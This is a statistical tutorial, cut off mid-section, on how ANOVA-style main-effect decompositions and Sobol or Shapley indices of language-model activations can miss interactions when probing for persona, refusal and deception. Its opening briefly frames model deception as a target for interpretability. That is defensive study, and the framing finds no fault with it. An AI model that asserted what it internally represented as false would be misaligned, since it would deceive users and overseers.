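# What additive main-effect decompositions of activations miss about persona, refusal and deception in language models

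## How activations are split into main effects, interactions and a remainder

An additive main-effect decomposition uses averages to describe a language model's internal state. A language model predicts the next token of a text (a word or piece of a word) by passing vectors of numbers through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. Interpretability researchers, who study what these vectors encode, often write prompts that differ in known ways, record an activation for each prompt, and average the activations. A main effect is the average shift in activation associated with one of these differences, taken over all the others. Adding the main effects to the overall mean approximates each activation in the set. Because this approximation is additive, it leaves out whatever depends on a particular combination of differences.

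People use such averages to look for variables that matter for safety, including the persona in which a model writes, whether it is about to refuse a request, and whether it asserts something that it represents internally as false. At least some of these seem to be combinations of other variables. Deception, for example, requires a mismatch between what the model asserts and what it believes. It therefore matters what the averages keep and what they drop, which can be worked out with algebra that is about a century old.

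### Activations and grids of prompts

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds to a running vector, called the residual stream, instead of replacing it. (The name is unrelated to a residual in statistics, the part of the data that a fit leaves over.) Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, write out the standard layer in two steps. An attention block, which moves information between token positions, reads the residual stream and adds its output to it. A feed-forward block, which works on each position separately, then does the same. Both blocks read the residual stream through a normalization step that rescales it.

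A grid of prompts contains every combination of the things that vary. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026), for example, each model solved 20 programming tasks in every programming language of a corpus. The function to implement is one factor and the programming language is the other. Each function or language is a level of its factor, and each combination of a function and a language is a cell. A design is balanced when every cell has the same number of examples.

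Write h for an activation, i for the level of factor a, j for the level of factor b, and r for one of the examples in a cell. Then

h(i, j, r) = μ + α(i) + β(j) + γ(i, j) + ε(i, j, r)

with these definitions:

- μ, the mean, is the average of h over the whole grid.
- α(i), the main effect of a, is the average of h over all prompts with a at level i, minus μ.
- β(j), the main effect of b, is the average of h over all prompts with b at level j, minus μ.
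- γ(i, j), the interaction, is the average of h in cell (i, j), minus μ, α(i) and β(j).
- ε(i, j, r), the within-cell remainder, is h minus the average of its cell.

Every term is a vector with the same dimension as the activation. The formula holds without any assumptions, because everything except h cancels when the definitions of the terms are substituted in. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the split to activations with three factors and calls it "an exact identity rather than an approximation". Dropping γ makes the formula an approximation.

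*Everyone Was Right* (2026), which is about how language models represent words, illustrates the interaction with "walk" used as a verb. Part of the prediction of the next token comes from the form "walk", whatever its word class. Another part comes from the class of verbs, whichever verb it is. The interaction is what is specific to "walk" as a verb beyond those two parts. *Everyone Was Right* checks the measurement on an artificial language of 600 tokens, built so that the strength of each effect could be set, including to zero.

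### Why the terms are orthogonal

Each term averages to zero over any factor on which it depends. For α this is immediate, since the level averages themselves average to μ. For γ, hold j fixed and average over i: the cell averages become μ + β(j), the definition subtracts exactly that, and α contributes nothing. Arora and colleagues derive orthogonality from this fact alone. Of any two different terms, one depends on a factor that the other lacks. Average their inner product over that factor first; one term stays constant and the other vanishes. For the two main effects this reads

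average of ⟨α(i), β(j)⟩ over all i and j = ⟨average of α, average of β⟩ = 0

The first equality requires the two factors to be independent, which a balanced grid guarantees. It fails when the factors are correlated. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur, 2011) handles that case, but keeps two terms orthogonal only when one is nested in the other. The remainder ε averages to zero within every cell, so it is orthogonal to anything constant within cells.

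This orthogonality holds on average over the grid, so α(i) and β(j) need not be perpendicular in activation space. The result holds even if both factors move activations along the same axis.

Since the cross terms vanish, squared lengths add up:

average of ‖h − μ‖² = V(a) + V(b) + V(ab) + V(rem)

Here V(a) is the average of ‖α(i)‖², and the other terms follow the same pattern. Dividing each term by the left-hand side gives its variance share. Three factors give three main effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction, and p factors give 2^p − 1 terms in total. The number of prompts needed for a full grid grows quickly, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge. Three factors with twelve levels each need 1,728 prompts.

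Small samples tend to inflate the interaction share more than the main-effect shares. With I levels of a, J levels of b and n examples per cell, each cell average contains leftover noise with variance V(rem)/n. A fraction (I − 1)(J − 1)/(IJ) of that variance ends up in the estimated interaction, and (I − 1)/(IJ) in the estimated main effect of a. On a ten-by-ten grid the fractions are 81% and 9%, so a large raw interaction share from one example per cell may be mostly noise. *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014), a neuroscience preprint, corrects for a similar problem by constructing a data matrix with about the same noise and no signal, splitting it in the same way and subtracting its variances.

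### Sobol indices

*Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* (Owen, 2012) traces the analysis of variance (ANOVA) to Fisher and Mackenzie's 1923 work on finite grids of factor levels. Hoeffding extended it to functions of continuous inputs in 1948, and this version is called functional ANOVA. Sobol' arrived at the same decomposition in 1969 by expanding a function in an orthonormal basis and grouping the terms by the set of inputs they depend on.

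Sobol indices turn the variance components into measures of importance for one factor. With two factors and total variance V,

- the first-order index of a is V(a)/V
- the total index of a is [V(a) + V(ab)]/V

With more factors, the total index includes every interaction involving a. The first-order index is never larger than the total index, and the difference between them is the part of a's influence that depends on other factors. Owen credits both measures to Sobol', while *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) credits the total index to Homma and Saltelli.

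The total index can also be interpreted through matched pairs of prompts that differ only in a, with the second level of a drawn afresh. When the within-cell remainder is negligible, half the average squared distance between the paired activations equals V(a) + V(ab). Owen gives this formula for scalar functions, and it applies to each entry of the activation vector. The individual pair differences therefore contain the interaction, but averaging the difference vectors before computing the length removes it.

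The sum of all the factors' total indices measures how far a function is from additive. *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (2020), which applies the idea to a neural network classifier, calls this sum the mean dimension. It equals 1 for a purely additive function and rises as higher-order interactions account for more of the variance.

### Scaling the dimensions

Sobol' defined these indices for a single output number, but an activation has thousands of entries. The usual extension computes the variance due to factor a in each entry, sums over the entries, and divides by the summed total variance. In matrix form, the ratio is Tr C(a) / Tr Σ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, C(a) is the covariance matrix of the main effect of a, and Tr sums the diagonal. It equals V(a)/V, because a vector's squared length is the sum of its squared entries. *Multivariate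 sensitivity analysis for a large-scale climate impact and adaptation model* (2022) uses the same trace to compute total indices.

Gamboa, Janon and colleagues (2013), in *Sensitivity indices for multivariate outputs*, give the best argument for this choice. They prove that, among indices of the form Tr(M C)/Tr(M Σ) with a fixed weighting matrix M, only those with equal weights on all coordinates are unaffected by rotations of the output space. In their counterexample, a drives one coordinate and b drives another with equal variance, and the coordinates have weights λ₁ and λ₂. The index of a is then λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂). Swapping the two coordinates changes it to λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂), although only the order of the entries has changed.

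Stretching a coordinate, however, does change the shares of variance. In the same example with equal weights, a accounts for half the variance. If its coordinate is multiplied by ten, a accounts for 100/101 of the variance, although a and b can be read off the two coordinates just as well as before. *Sensitivity analysis for multidimensional and functional outputs* (2013) offers an index that avoids this, Tr(Σ⁻¹C)/k for k coordinates. In effect, the index first rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, and it stays at one half in the example. But directions with hardly any variance then count as much as the dominant ones. *Sobol' Matrices For Multi-Output Models With Quantified Uncertainty* (2025) states that no generally accepted extension to several outputs exists.

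The choice of scaling matters for language models. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that of the roughly 40,000 entries in a hidden state of LLaMA2-7B, at most four are "massive", often several orders of magnitude above the median. In Qwen3-4B, according to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), they arise at one layer, on the first token, and the residual connections carry them to later layers. If a grid has token position as a factor and includes the first token, a handful of coordinates could therefore account for most of the raw variance. This is less likely if the grid records only the last token. Raw variance also doesn't reflect the input each later block works with, because the block first normalizes the residual stream. A variance share is therefore hard to interpret unless the scaling is reported with it.

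Comparisons between terms are more reliable within one layer and under one scaling. In the programming grid of *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, main effects tied to the computation become a major source of variance towards the middle layers, while the programming language accounts for more of the variance in earlier and later layers. In a control model, the programming language is the largest source of variance at every layer.

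### A difference in means is a main effect

Suppose a has two levels, 0 and 1. On a balanced grid, the average activation over all prompts with a = 1 is μ + α(1), because the other three terms average to zero across those prompts. Subtracting the average for a = 0 gives α(1) − α(0), which equals 2α(1) because the two main-effect vectors sum to zero. This difference in means therefore contains only the main effect of a. It is also a standard way to compute steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's output.

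*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) relies on the fact that averaging over its balanced grid gives the exact least-squares fit of a two-way ANOVA and cancels the effects of individual prompts and words. *ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) similarly fits main effects and pairwise interactions to network outputs by least squares on a grid, then recenters them so that each table of effects sums to zero. Of all additive approximations made of a constant vector plus one vector per level, the least-squares fit has the smallest squared error on the activations.

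The average conceals how much its ingredients differ. The simple effect of a at a fixed level j of b is

[α(1) − α(0)] + [γ(1, j) − γ(0, j)]

and the difference in means is the average of these simple effects over j. If they agree for every j, the interaction is zero. If they are equal and opposite, the average is zero and the interaction is everything.

### Exclusive-or and conjunctions

In one of the simplest possible representations, a model encodes a variable z along a single direction, so that h = z·v + (everything else), where v is a fixed unit vector and the rest does not depend on z or its factors a and b. Projecting h onto v recovers z up to a constant and noise, so a linear probe (a linear classifier trained to read a label from activations) can read z easily. Because v is constant, splitting h amounts to splitting the scalar z and multiplying each piece by v. The shares of z's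 variance therefore depend only on how z varies with a and b.

Two functions of two-level factors, with each level equally likely, show how far apart the outcomes can be.

| Function | a | b | Value | Mean | Effect of a | Effect of b | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 |
| a and b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 |
| a and b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
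| a and b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 |
| exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | +1/2 |
| exclusive-or | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | +1/2 |
| exclusive-or | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

The exclusive-or of a and b is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Knowing a alone leaves the probability of a 1 at one half, and the same is true of b, so both main effects are zero and the interaction accounts for all the variance. For "a and b", the two main effects and the interaction each have size 1/4 in every cell. Each therefore has variance 1/16, which is one third of the total of 3/16. The first-order index of a is 1/3, and its total index, which includes the interaction, is 2/3.

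The conjunction of k factors, which is 1 only when all of them are 1, follows from Boolean Fourier analysis. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) sets out the basis: one function for each subset of the factors, equal to +1 or −1 according to whether an even or odd number of factors in the subset are 1. These functions are orthonormal when the levels are equally likely and independent. A single two-level factor equals (1 − χ)/2, where χ is its basis function. Multiply k such expressions together and every subset receives a coefficient of the same size, 2^(−k). The variance of a function is the sum of the squared coefficients over non-empty subsets, and *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) groups these squares by the size of the subset, which here is the order of the effect. There are 2^k − 1 non-empty subsets and k of them have a single member. The main effects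 together therefore hold

k / (2^k − 1)

of the variance. That is 2/3 for two factors, 3/7 for three, 4/15 for four and just under 1% for ten. With three factors the pairwise interactions hold another 3/7 and the three-way interaction 1/7. The total index of each single factor meanwhile stays slightly above one half however many factors there are, because half of all subsets contain it.

The additive approximation can still be useful for a conjunction even as its share falls. For "a and b", the mean plus the main effects comes to −1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4 in the four cells, so a threshold at 1/2 still picks out the right one. With k factors, the approximation is still highest in the right cell, but its lead over the nearest competitors is only 2/2^k, compared with 1 for the original variable. For ten factors the lead is about 1/500, and modest noise is enough to hide it. For exclusive-or, the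 approximation has the same value in every cell, so no threshold can separate them.

### One direction, different terms

In the exclusive-or case, a linear representation lies wholly in an interaction. "Linear" describes how one reads z from the activation, while "main effect" and "interaction" describe how z depends on the factors chosen for the grid. It is easy to confuse the two, for example by keeping only the main effects because features are supposed to be linear. Researchers have found exclusive-or features in a real language model.

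Whether a variable counts as a main effect or an interaction depends on which factors the analyst chooses. The same four cells, with the same activations, can be described by a and c, where c is the exclusive-or of a and b. The levels are still balanced and independent, but the variable along v is now a pure main effect of c, and b is the interaction of a and c.

Arora and colleagues prove a version of this with twelve levels. Their prompts mention two months, A and B, and the interval B − A, counted around the year, depends on both. Averaging all activations with the same interval and subtracting the overall mean gives exactly the average of the AB interaction over those prompts. The main effects of A and B drop out because each still runs through all twelve months. So a difference in means can recover an interaction that the main effects miss, provided that the analyst already knows which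 combination to average over.

An interaction can also appear without any new variable behind it. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, in a post on attributing a network's behavior to combinations of inputs, discuss the product of two variables x and y. When these are independent, the main effect of x is its deviation from its mean times the mean of y, and the interaction is the product of the two deviations. Suppose x is +1 or −1 and y is 1 or 2. The main effect of x then holds 90% of the variance and the interaction 10%, but the 10% arises only because y scales the effect of x. If y is instead +1 or −1, the main effects are zero and the product is exclusive-or in another coding. The interaction share of the same product is therefore 10% or 100%, depending on which values of y the grid contains. Still, the post gives good advice in saying that people who don't measure interactions should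 notice that they are assuming them to be zero.

Song and Zhong found the same pattern at a larger scale when they split the activations of GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2 on ordinary text. Their factors are a token's position and the sequence it occurs in, which they call its context. The position means follow a smooth, often spiral curve in roughly ten dimensions, and the context means cluster by topic. The position and context vectors are also nearly perpendicular, which the decomposition does not guarantee. The average cosine between them is about 0.05 in GPT-2, though it is between 0.19 and 0.32 in Llama 2.

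Each cell of their grid contains a single activation, so the interaction and the within-cell remainder merge into one leftover term, which they describe as capturing higher-order effects. Most of the variance due to the current word's identity would also have to be in this term, however simply the model encodes it, because which word appears depends largely on the combination of sequence and position.

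### Variance share, effect direction and causal use

A term's share of the variance is a poor guide to how much the model depends on it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that learned to classify two features of its input, one easy and linear, the other hard and strongly nonlinear, and classified both correctly on new data. At the last layer before the output, both features played the same role, since a linear classification followed in each case, but the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance there and the hard one around 5%. The experiments come from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which also verified in some cases that the representations play a causal role.

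Two causes account for most of the gap. First, networks tend to learn easy features earlier, and features learned earlier take up more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Second, a network can represent a nonlinear feature in several ways that are not equivalent. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of exclusive-or, where the network has a choice of intermediate boundaries, and this spreads the variance over more dimensions. A strongly nonlinear function of the inputs falls into the interactions on a grid over those inputs. If training gives such functions little variance even when the output depends on them, a small interaction share is weak grounds for dropping the interactions. The experiments used small networks and artificial features, although similar biases appeared in transformers.

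If a model represents a conjunction z of k factors along a direction v, the difference in means for any one factor is v divided by 2^(k−1). This difference is small when k is large, but it points exactly along v, so projecting individual activations onto it recovers all of z, including the interactions. If the model also represents one of the factors, a, along another direction u, the difference in means for a is a mixture of u and v, and the projection depends on both a and z.

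A factor's effect direction is also not always the best direction for reading that factor. For example, suppose factor a adds either +1 or −1 to both of two coordinates, and factor b adds either +10 or −10 to the first coordinate only. The average activations for the two values of a differ along (1, 1), but a projection onto (1, 1) mostly measures b. The second coordinate alone gives a without error.

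Neuroscientists built this difference into their tools. In *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016) reanalyzed recordings from 832 prefrontal neurons in monkeys that compared two vibrations on a fingertip, with six frequencies of the first vibration crossed with two decisions. They split the activity into parts for time, stimulus, decision, the interaction of stimulus and decision, and noise, which they call "fully analogous" to the split in ANOVA. For each part, the method fits an encoder axis, along which the averages lie, and a decoder axis, onto which one projects the activity to read the variable. Two older methods that pick one component each for stimulus and decision captured 22% and 23% of the variance. The first six ordinary principal components captured 69%, but each could mix stimulus, decision and time. *Gesture encoding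 in human left precentral gyrus neuronal ensembles* applies demixed PCA to recordings from a human brain, with time, gesture and hand condition as factors.

Interventions test whether the model uses a term. In an ablation, the experimenter removes a component from the activation, runs the rest of the model, and compares the output with the original. In a substitution, the experimenter replaces the activation with chosen components, such as the mean plus one interaction. Arora and colleagues did both and found that removing some interaction terms with a clear geometric order hardly affected the model's accuracy. The model may therefore not use a structure for a given task, even if the structure is visible in the averages or a probe can decode it.

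"Removing the main effects" can mean two different experiments. The first subtracts the two main-effect terms from each activation. In the earlier example of "a and b" along v, this leaves 1/2, 0, 0 and 1/2 in the four cells, so v no longer distinguishes "both" from "neither" but still distinguishes them from "exactly one". The second projects out v, the direction the main effects would have identified, which removes the mean, the main effects and the interaction together. Projection can change the model's behavior a great deal even when the main effects account for little of the variance, because it also removes everything else along v.

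## How the choice of prompts changes the result

A main effect is an average over prompts, so it depends on which prompts the researcher wrote as well as on the model. On a balanced grid of prompts, a difference in means contains only one factor's main effect. But prompts are rarely balanced by accident. For example, people who write prompts for a villain persona may well include more harmful requests than they would for other personas.

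### A persona direction made of harm

Suppose a researcher wants a direction for the villain persona and has 100 prompts.

| | Harmful request | Benign request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villain persona | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Neutral persona | 10 | 40 | 50 |

Suppose also that the persona has no effect on the activation, while a harmful request shifts it by a vector d. Since 40 of the 50 villain prompts are harmful, the average villain activation is shifted by 0.8d, while the average neutral activation is shifted by 0.2d. The difference in means is therefore 0.6d, a "persona direction" that points along the harm direction. Collecting more prompts in the same proportions would only estimate 0.6d more precisely. Steering with this vector might change how the model responds, which would seem to confirm that the vector represents the persona.

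If the persona shifts the activation by the same vector v for both kinds of request, the persona difference is v + 0.6d and the harm difference is d + 0.6v, so each direction contains part of the other.

The researcher can solve the problem here by averaging within cells first. She compares villain and neutral prompts among the harmful requests, does the same among the benign ones, and averages the two differences. In the original example, both differences are zero. This method makes the estimate noisier, because a cell with 10 prompts now counts as much as a cell with 40. Its variance is 56% higher than it would be with 25 prompts in every cell.

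### Type I, II and III sums of squares

Statisticians can divide the variance in such data in several ways, usually using sums of squares, which are variance components before division by the number of observations. In *From design of experiments to analysis of variance of multivariate data*, Camacho, Ezenarro and colleagues (2026) review the practice in chemistry, where a single sample can yield thousands of measurements, much as a prompt yields an activation with thousands of entries. They explain that when cells contain different numbers of observations, the factors' columns in the regression become correlated, so the sums of squares may not add up to the total. The effect is often negligible when the imbalance is small.

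The three common methods differ in what they hold constant:

- Type I adds the factors to a regression one at a time and credits each with the extra variance it explains. The result depends on the order.
- Type II credits each main effect with what it adds to the other main effects, leaving interactions out of the regression.
- Type III credits each main effect with what it adds to all the other terms, including the interactions.

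In the example, with d of length 1 and no noise, the total sum of squares is 25.

| Method | Persona | Harm | Interaction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I, persona first | 9 | 16 | 0 | 25 |
| Type I, harm first | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Type II | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Type III | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

Persona and harm predict the same 9 units equally well, and the methods differ in which factor they assign those units to. A plain difference in means for persona corresponds to the first row, where 36% of the variance is attributed to persona.

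The methods also estimate different effects when the persona matters more for one kind of request than for the other. For the first factor entered, Type I weights every prompt equally, so it compares raw averages. Type III weights every cell average equally, which is the within-cell averaging described above. Type II also averages the simple effects, but gives more weight to the more precisely estimated ones. For a factor with two levels, the weight is n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two cells being compared. In the example, the weight is 8 for both harmful and benign requests, so Types II and III agree. If the benign requests were split into 2 villain and 48 neutral prompts, their weight would fall to 1.92, and harmful requests would get about 81% of the total weight in the Type II persona effect.

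*Hypothesis Testing in PROC GLM*, a manual page for the statistical software SAS, gives an example with one or two observations per cell, where factor a has three levels and factor b has two. Type II weights the three simple effects of b by 2/7, 2/7 and 3/7, while Type III weights each by 1/3. The sum of squares for a is 494.0 under Type I, 499.1 under Type II and 479.1 under Type III. The sums of squares for all the terms add up to the whole model's 520.5 under Type I, but to 525.6 under Type II and 504.3 under Type III.

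The interaction is 15.7 in all three cases. Smith and Cribbie (2014), in *Factorial ANOVA with unbalanced data*, explain that with two factors the methods always give the same interaction, because each compares the full model with the additive one. With three factors, they always give the same result only for the three-way interaction. The choice of method therefore changes only the main effects in a two-factor grid, but it can also change the pairwise interactions in a larger one.

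Smith and Cribbie recommend Type II sums of squares for main effects, as does Langsrud in *ANOVA for unbalanced data*. Type II has the most statistical power when there is no interaction, while Type III involves comparison with an odd model that includes an interaction but omits one of its main effects. Smith and Cribbie argue that if the interaction is large, the main effects are of dubious value however one weights them. Their opponents reply that researchers can rarely be confident that there is no interaction, and that a non-significant test does not establish its absence.

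Type III sums of squares are better suited than Type II to deciding whether main effects are enough to describe activations. Type II is most attractive when interactions are zero, which is the assumption in doubt. Type III weights cells equally, so it gives the same main effects as a balanced grid would, apart from noise. SAS's *Type III and IV SS and Estimable Functions* explains that, with no cells missing, Type III tests the same hypothesis whatever the cell counts, whereas the Type II hypothesis for a main effect depends on those counts if the model includes an interaction.

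Main effects have no agreed definition when cells contain unequal numbers of observations. In *Essential Properties of Type III∗ Methods*, LaMotte (2024) recounts that in 1973 four computer programs gave different results for the same unbalanced two-way data set, and none of them clearly defined the effects it tested. Anyone who reports the "main effect of persona" on unequal cells should therefore say how they weighted the cells.

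### Empty cells

Weighting can't help if a cell has no prompts at all. Suppose the villain persona never appears with a benign request. The interaction is the persona effect on harmful requests minus the persona effect on benign requests, and the second of these is now unknown. So are both equally weighted main effects. A researcher can fill the gap with

villain, benign = villain, harmful + neutral, benign − neutral, harmful

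but this formula is correct only if the interaction is zero. The additive model will fit the three remaining cell averages perfectly, and the fit says nothing about whether additivity holds.

In larger grids, some comparisons can still be estimated when cells are empty. In *Deconstructing Type III*, LaMotte (2017) works through a three-by-three grid. If one corner cell is empty, the data determine only one of the two independent comparisons that make up each main effect, and three of the four that make up the interaction. If the whole diagonal is empty, the six remaining cells allow five independent comparisons. None of these is a main effect as a balanced grid would define it, and only one is an interaction.

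In both cases, software still reports two Type III degrees of freedom (independent comparisons) for each main effect, as it would for a complete grid, but some of these come from other contrasts between cells. With one corner empty, for example, LaMotte finds that the Type III effect of the first factor includes a comparison of two cells in one row with four cells in the other two rows, which is not a main effect in the usual sense. A table of variance shares may therefore look complete even though some entries don't measure the effects named in their labels.

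The combinations missing from safety-related prompt grids are often the interesting ones. If a dataset has no prompts in which a villain gets an innocent request, researchers can't use it to tell whether a model represents villainy, harm, or the conjunction of the two.

### Independent factors with unequal frequencies

Making the factors independent removes the overlap, but the variance shares still depend on how often each level occurs. If a and b are each present with probability p, independently of each other, the conjunction z has mean p² and variance p²(1 − p²).

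Given a, the average of z is p·a, because b is present with probability p. The main effect of a is therefore p(a − p), which has variance p² · p(1 − p) = p³(1 − p). The main effect of b has the same variance. Together they hold

2p³(1 − p) / [p²(1 − p²)] = 2p / (1 + p)

of the total. The interaction is (a − p)(b − p) and holds the remaining (1 − p)/(1 + p).

| p | Main effects | Interaction | First-order index of a | Total index of a |
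|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 82% | 9% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 5% | 47% | 53% |

The function and the direction that encodes it are the same in every row. When both factors are common, z is nearly always 1 if a is present, so a alone predicts z well, but a alone gives little information about z when both are rare. For three factors, the main-effect share is 3p²(1 − p)/(1 − p³), which rises from under 3% at p = 0.1 to 90% at p = 0.9.

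"a or b" is the negation of "not a and not b", so its main effects account for 95% of the variance at p = 0.1 and 18% at p = 0.9. Exclusive-or has no main effects at p = 0.5, but it looks mostly additive when the factors are rare. At p = 0.1 its main effects account for 78% of the variance, because a and b rarely occur together and the function is close to a + b.

A balanced grid fixes p at one half for every two-level factor. This makes the terms orthogonal and the results comparable, but the main effects' 67% share of the variance for a conjunction depends partly on that choice of p. If both factors are rare in users' requests, the main effects will account for much less of the variance across those requests. A researcher who has measured every cell can use the cell averages to recompute the shares for any assumed frequencies, without running the model again. Reporting the shares for a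 few sets of frequencies would show whether a small interaction share stays small as the frequencies change.

### Generalized Sobol indices for dependent factors

Sometimes the researcher wants to describe the dependence between factors too, as when the prompts come from real conversations. In the villain example, the ordinary first-order index is 0.36 for persona and 1 for harm. These add up to 1.36, so they can't be shares of the variance.

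The generalized decomposition of Chastaing and colleagues is designed for this case. Since it makes only nested terms orthogonal, the two main effects may be correlated with each other, but the decomposition is still unique. With two factors, the generalized index of a is

[variance of a's main effect + covariance of the two main effects] / total variance

The index of b has the same form, and the interaction's index is its variance divided by the total variance. The three indices sum to 1. In the villain example, the decomposition correctly attributes all the variance to harm, so the index is 0 for persona and 1 for harm.

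The theorem requires every combination of levels to occur at least some fixed fraction as often as it would if the factors were independent. An empty cell violates this condition, so the generalization does not apply to incomplete grids.

The covariance term makes the indices hard to interpret. With both factors coded as +1 or −1, the cell counts in the villain example give a correlation of 0.6. Suppose that, along one direction, the persona adds +1 or −1 and harm adds −2 or +2, so the two push opposite ways when a villain gets a harmful request. The total variance is then 1 + 4 − 2.4 = 2.6. The persona index is (1 − 1.2)/2.6, or about −8%, and the harm index is about 108%. If the persona effect were 3 and the harm effect −5, the persona index would be exactly zero, even though the persona moves the activation.

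Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2013), in *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables*, suggest reporting the variance and covariance parts of each sensitivity index separately. If a factor has a large variance part and an equally large negative covariance part, the dependence between factors cancels that factor's own contribution. They caution that the conclusions may depend on how one splits the index, and call this an open problem.

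For activation vectors, the covariance part depends on the inner product of the persona and harm effects. It is zero if the two effects are perpendicular, however strongly persona and harm are correlated in the prompts. The covariance part is therefore large only when the factors are correlated in the prompts and their effects share a direction.

### Shapley effects

Shapley effects avoid negative numbers. They come from a rule in game theory for dividing the earnings of a group among its members. Let R(a) be the share of variance that the averages for each level of a explain, and R(a, b) the share that the cell averages explain. For two factors, the Shapley effect of a is

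½ [R(a) + R(a, b) − R(b)]

For two factors, the Shapley effect of factor a is the average of the share of variance a explains when it comes first and the share it adds when it comes second. With more factors, the average runs over all possible orders. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) describes this, for linear regression, as averaging Type I sums of squares over the orders. With two factors, this splits their shared variance equally between them. Shapley effects are never negative, and they sum to 1 if the factors explain all the variance.

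In the villain example, however, the rule is misleading. Persona explains 36% when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its Shapley effect is 18% and harm gets the other 82%. But the persona does nothing here, and it receives credit only because it occurs with harm.

Shapley effects also hide interactions. With two independent factors, the effect of a is V(a)/V plus half of V(ab)/V. If each factor's two levels are equally likely, both factors get 50% whether the function is a + b, "a and b", or exclusive-or, even though the interaction accounts for none of the variance in a + b and all of it in exclusive-or.

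Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque (2018), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs*, consider it an advantage that Shapley effects combine interaction and dependence into one number per input. That may suit an engineer who wants to rank the uncertain inputs of a simulation, but the combined number can't show whether main effects are enough. They also compare Shapley effects with two indices that keep more of the information. The "full" index includes what a factor shares with others through dependence, and the "independent" index excludes it. In the villain example, the full first-order index of persona is 36% and its independent index is zero, which suggests that something other than persona is responsible for the difference in means.

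### Noise that looks like interaction

Even a balanced grid overstates the interaction if each cell has few prompts, because much of the noise in the cell averages ends up there. With n independent prompts in each cell of an I-by-J grid, the expected squared length of the estimated interaction, averaged over cells, is

true value + [(I − 1)(J − 1) / (IJn)] × within-cell variance

In a ten-by-ten grid where each main effect has variance 1, the true interaction is zero and the within-cell variance is 4, the estimated interaction depends heavily on the number of prompts. It accounts for about 54% of the variance among the cell averages with one prompt per cell, 14% with 10 and under 2% with 100. The within-cell variance of an activation is a sum over thousands of entries, so it can easily exceed the variance from a real interaction that lies along only a few directions.

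A factor's raw share of the total sum of squares can be misleading, as an illustrative table in the tutorial by Camacho and colleagues shows. One factor accounts for 44% of the total but has 36 degrees of freedom. Its sum of squares per degree of freedom is 0.93, about the same as the residual's 0.95, so the whole 44% is consistent with noise. Another factor accounts for only 7% but has a single degree of freedom, and its effect is statistically significant.

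With only one observation per cell (n = 1), separating interaction from within-cell variation requires an extra assumption. In a ten-by-ten grid, the mean and the main effects use 19 of the 100 degrees of freedom, and the other 81 combine interaction and within-cell variation.

The usual remedy is replication, which means using several prompts per cell. The researcher estimates the within-cell variance, multiplies it by the factor above and subtracts the result. Alternatively, the researcher can split each cell's prompts into two halves, estimate the interaction from each half, and average the inner products of the two estimates over the cells. If the halves are independent, their noise cancels on average. This is a form of cross-fitting, which a study of refusal also uses. Both corrected estimates can be negative when the true interaction is small.

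Replicates are useful only if they are independent. Camacho and colleagues warn against pseudoreplicates, which are repeated measurements of the same unit, and suggest averaging them before the analysis. Twenty tokens from one response are pseudoreplicates, and so, to some extent, are twenty paraphrases of one request. Running the same prompt again doesn't help either, because the same text produces essentially the same activation. The "noise" in these grids is mostly differences between prompts that nobody listed as factors.

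Reusing the same requests under every persona helps keep persona separate from topic. But if the researcher then treats the request as a factor, each cell contains only one prompt. The interaction between persona and request can be calculated exactly for those prompts, but it is unclear whether it would recur with different wording.

Another check is to fit the additive approximation without some of the cells and then predict their activations. Large errors can come from interaction or noise, so the researcher needs a second model for comparison, such as one in which the interaction is the product of a row score and a column score. If this model predicts the held-out cells better, at least part of the interaction is real. If it doesn't, there may still be interaction specific to each cell, which can't be predicted from the other cells.

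### When response length differs between personas

A factor left out of the grid can produce the same confusion as unequal cells. The preprint *Persona Intensity Produces a Dose-Response Shift in KV-Cache Spectral Shape* is a good example because it reports each stage of an analysis that largely failed. The experiment used system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) with five levels of persona intensity, from a neutral baseline to a full character voice, in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. It measured the key-value cache, where a model stores vectors for earlier tokens so that its attention blocks can reuse them. The analysis summarized the cached vectors by their singular values, which measure how much the vectors extend along different directions.

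Longer responses put more tokens in the cache, so length can change these summaries regardless of persona. The first analysis corrected for length by using a single straight-line fit for all personas. Nine of 16 comparisons remained significant after a strict adjustment for multiple testing, with differences of up to 2.83 standard deviations.

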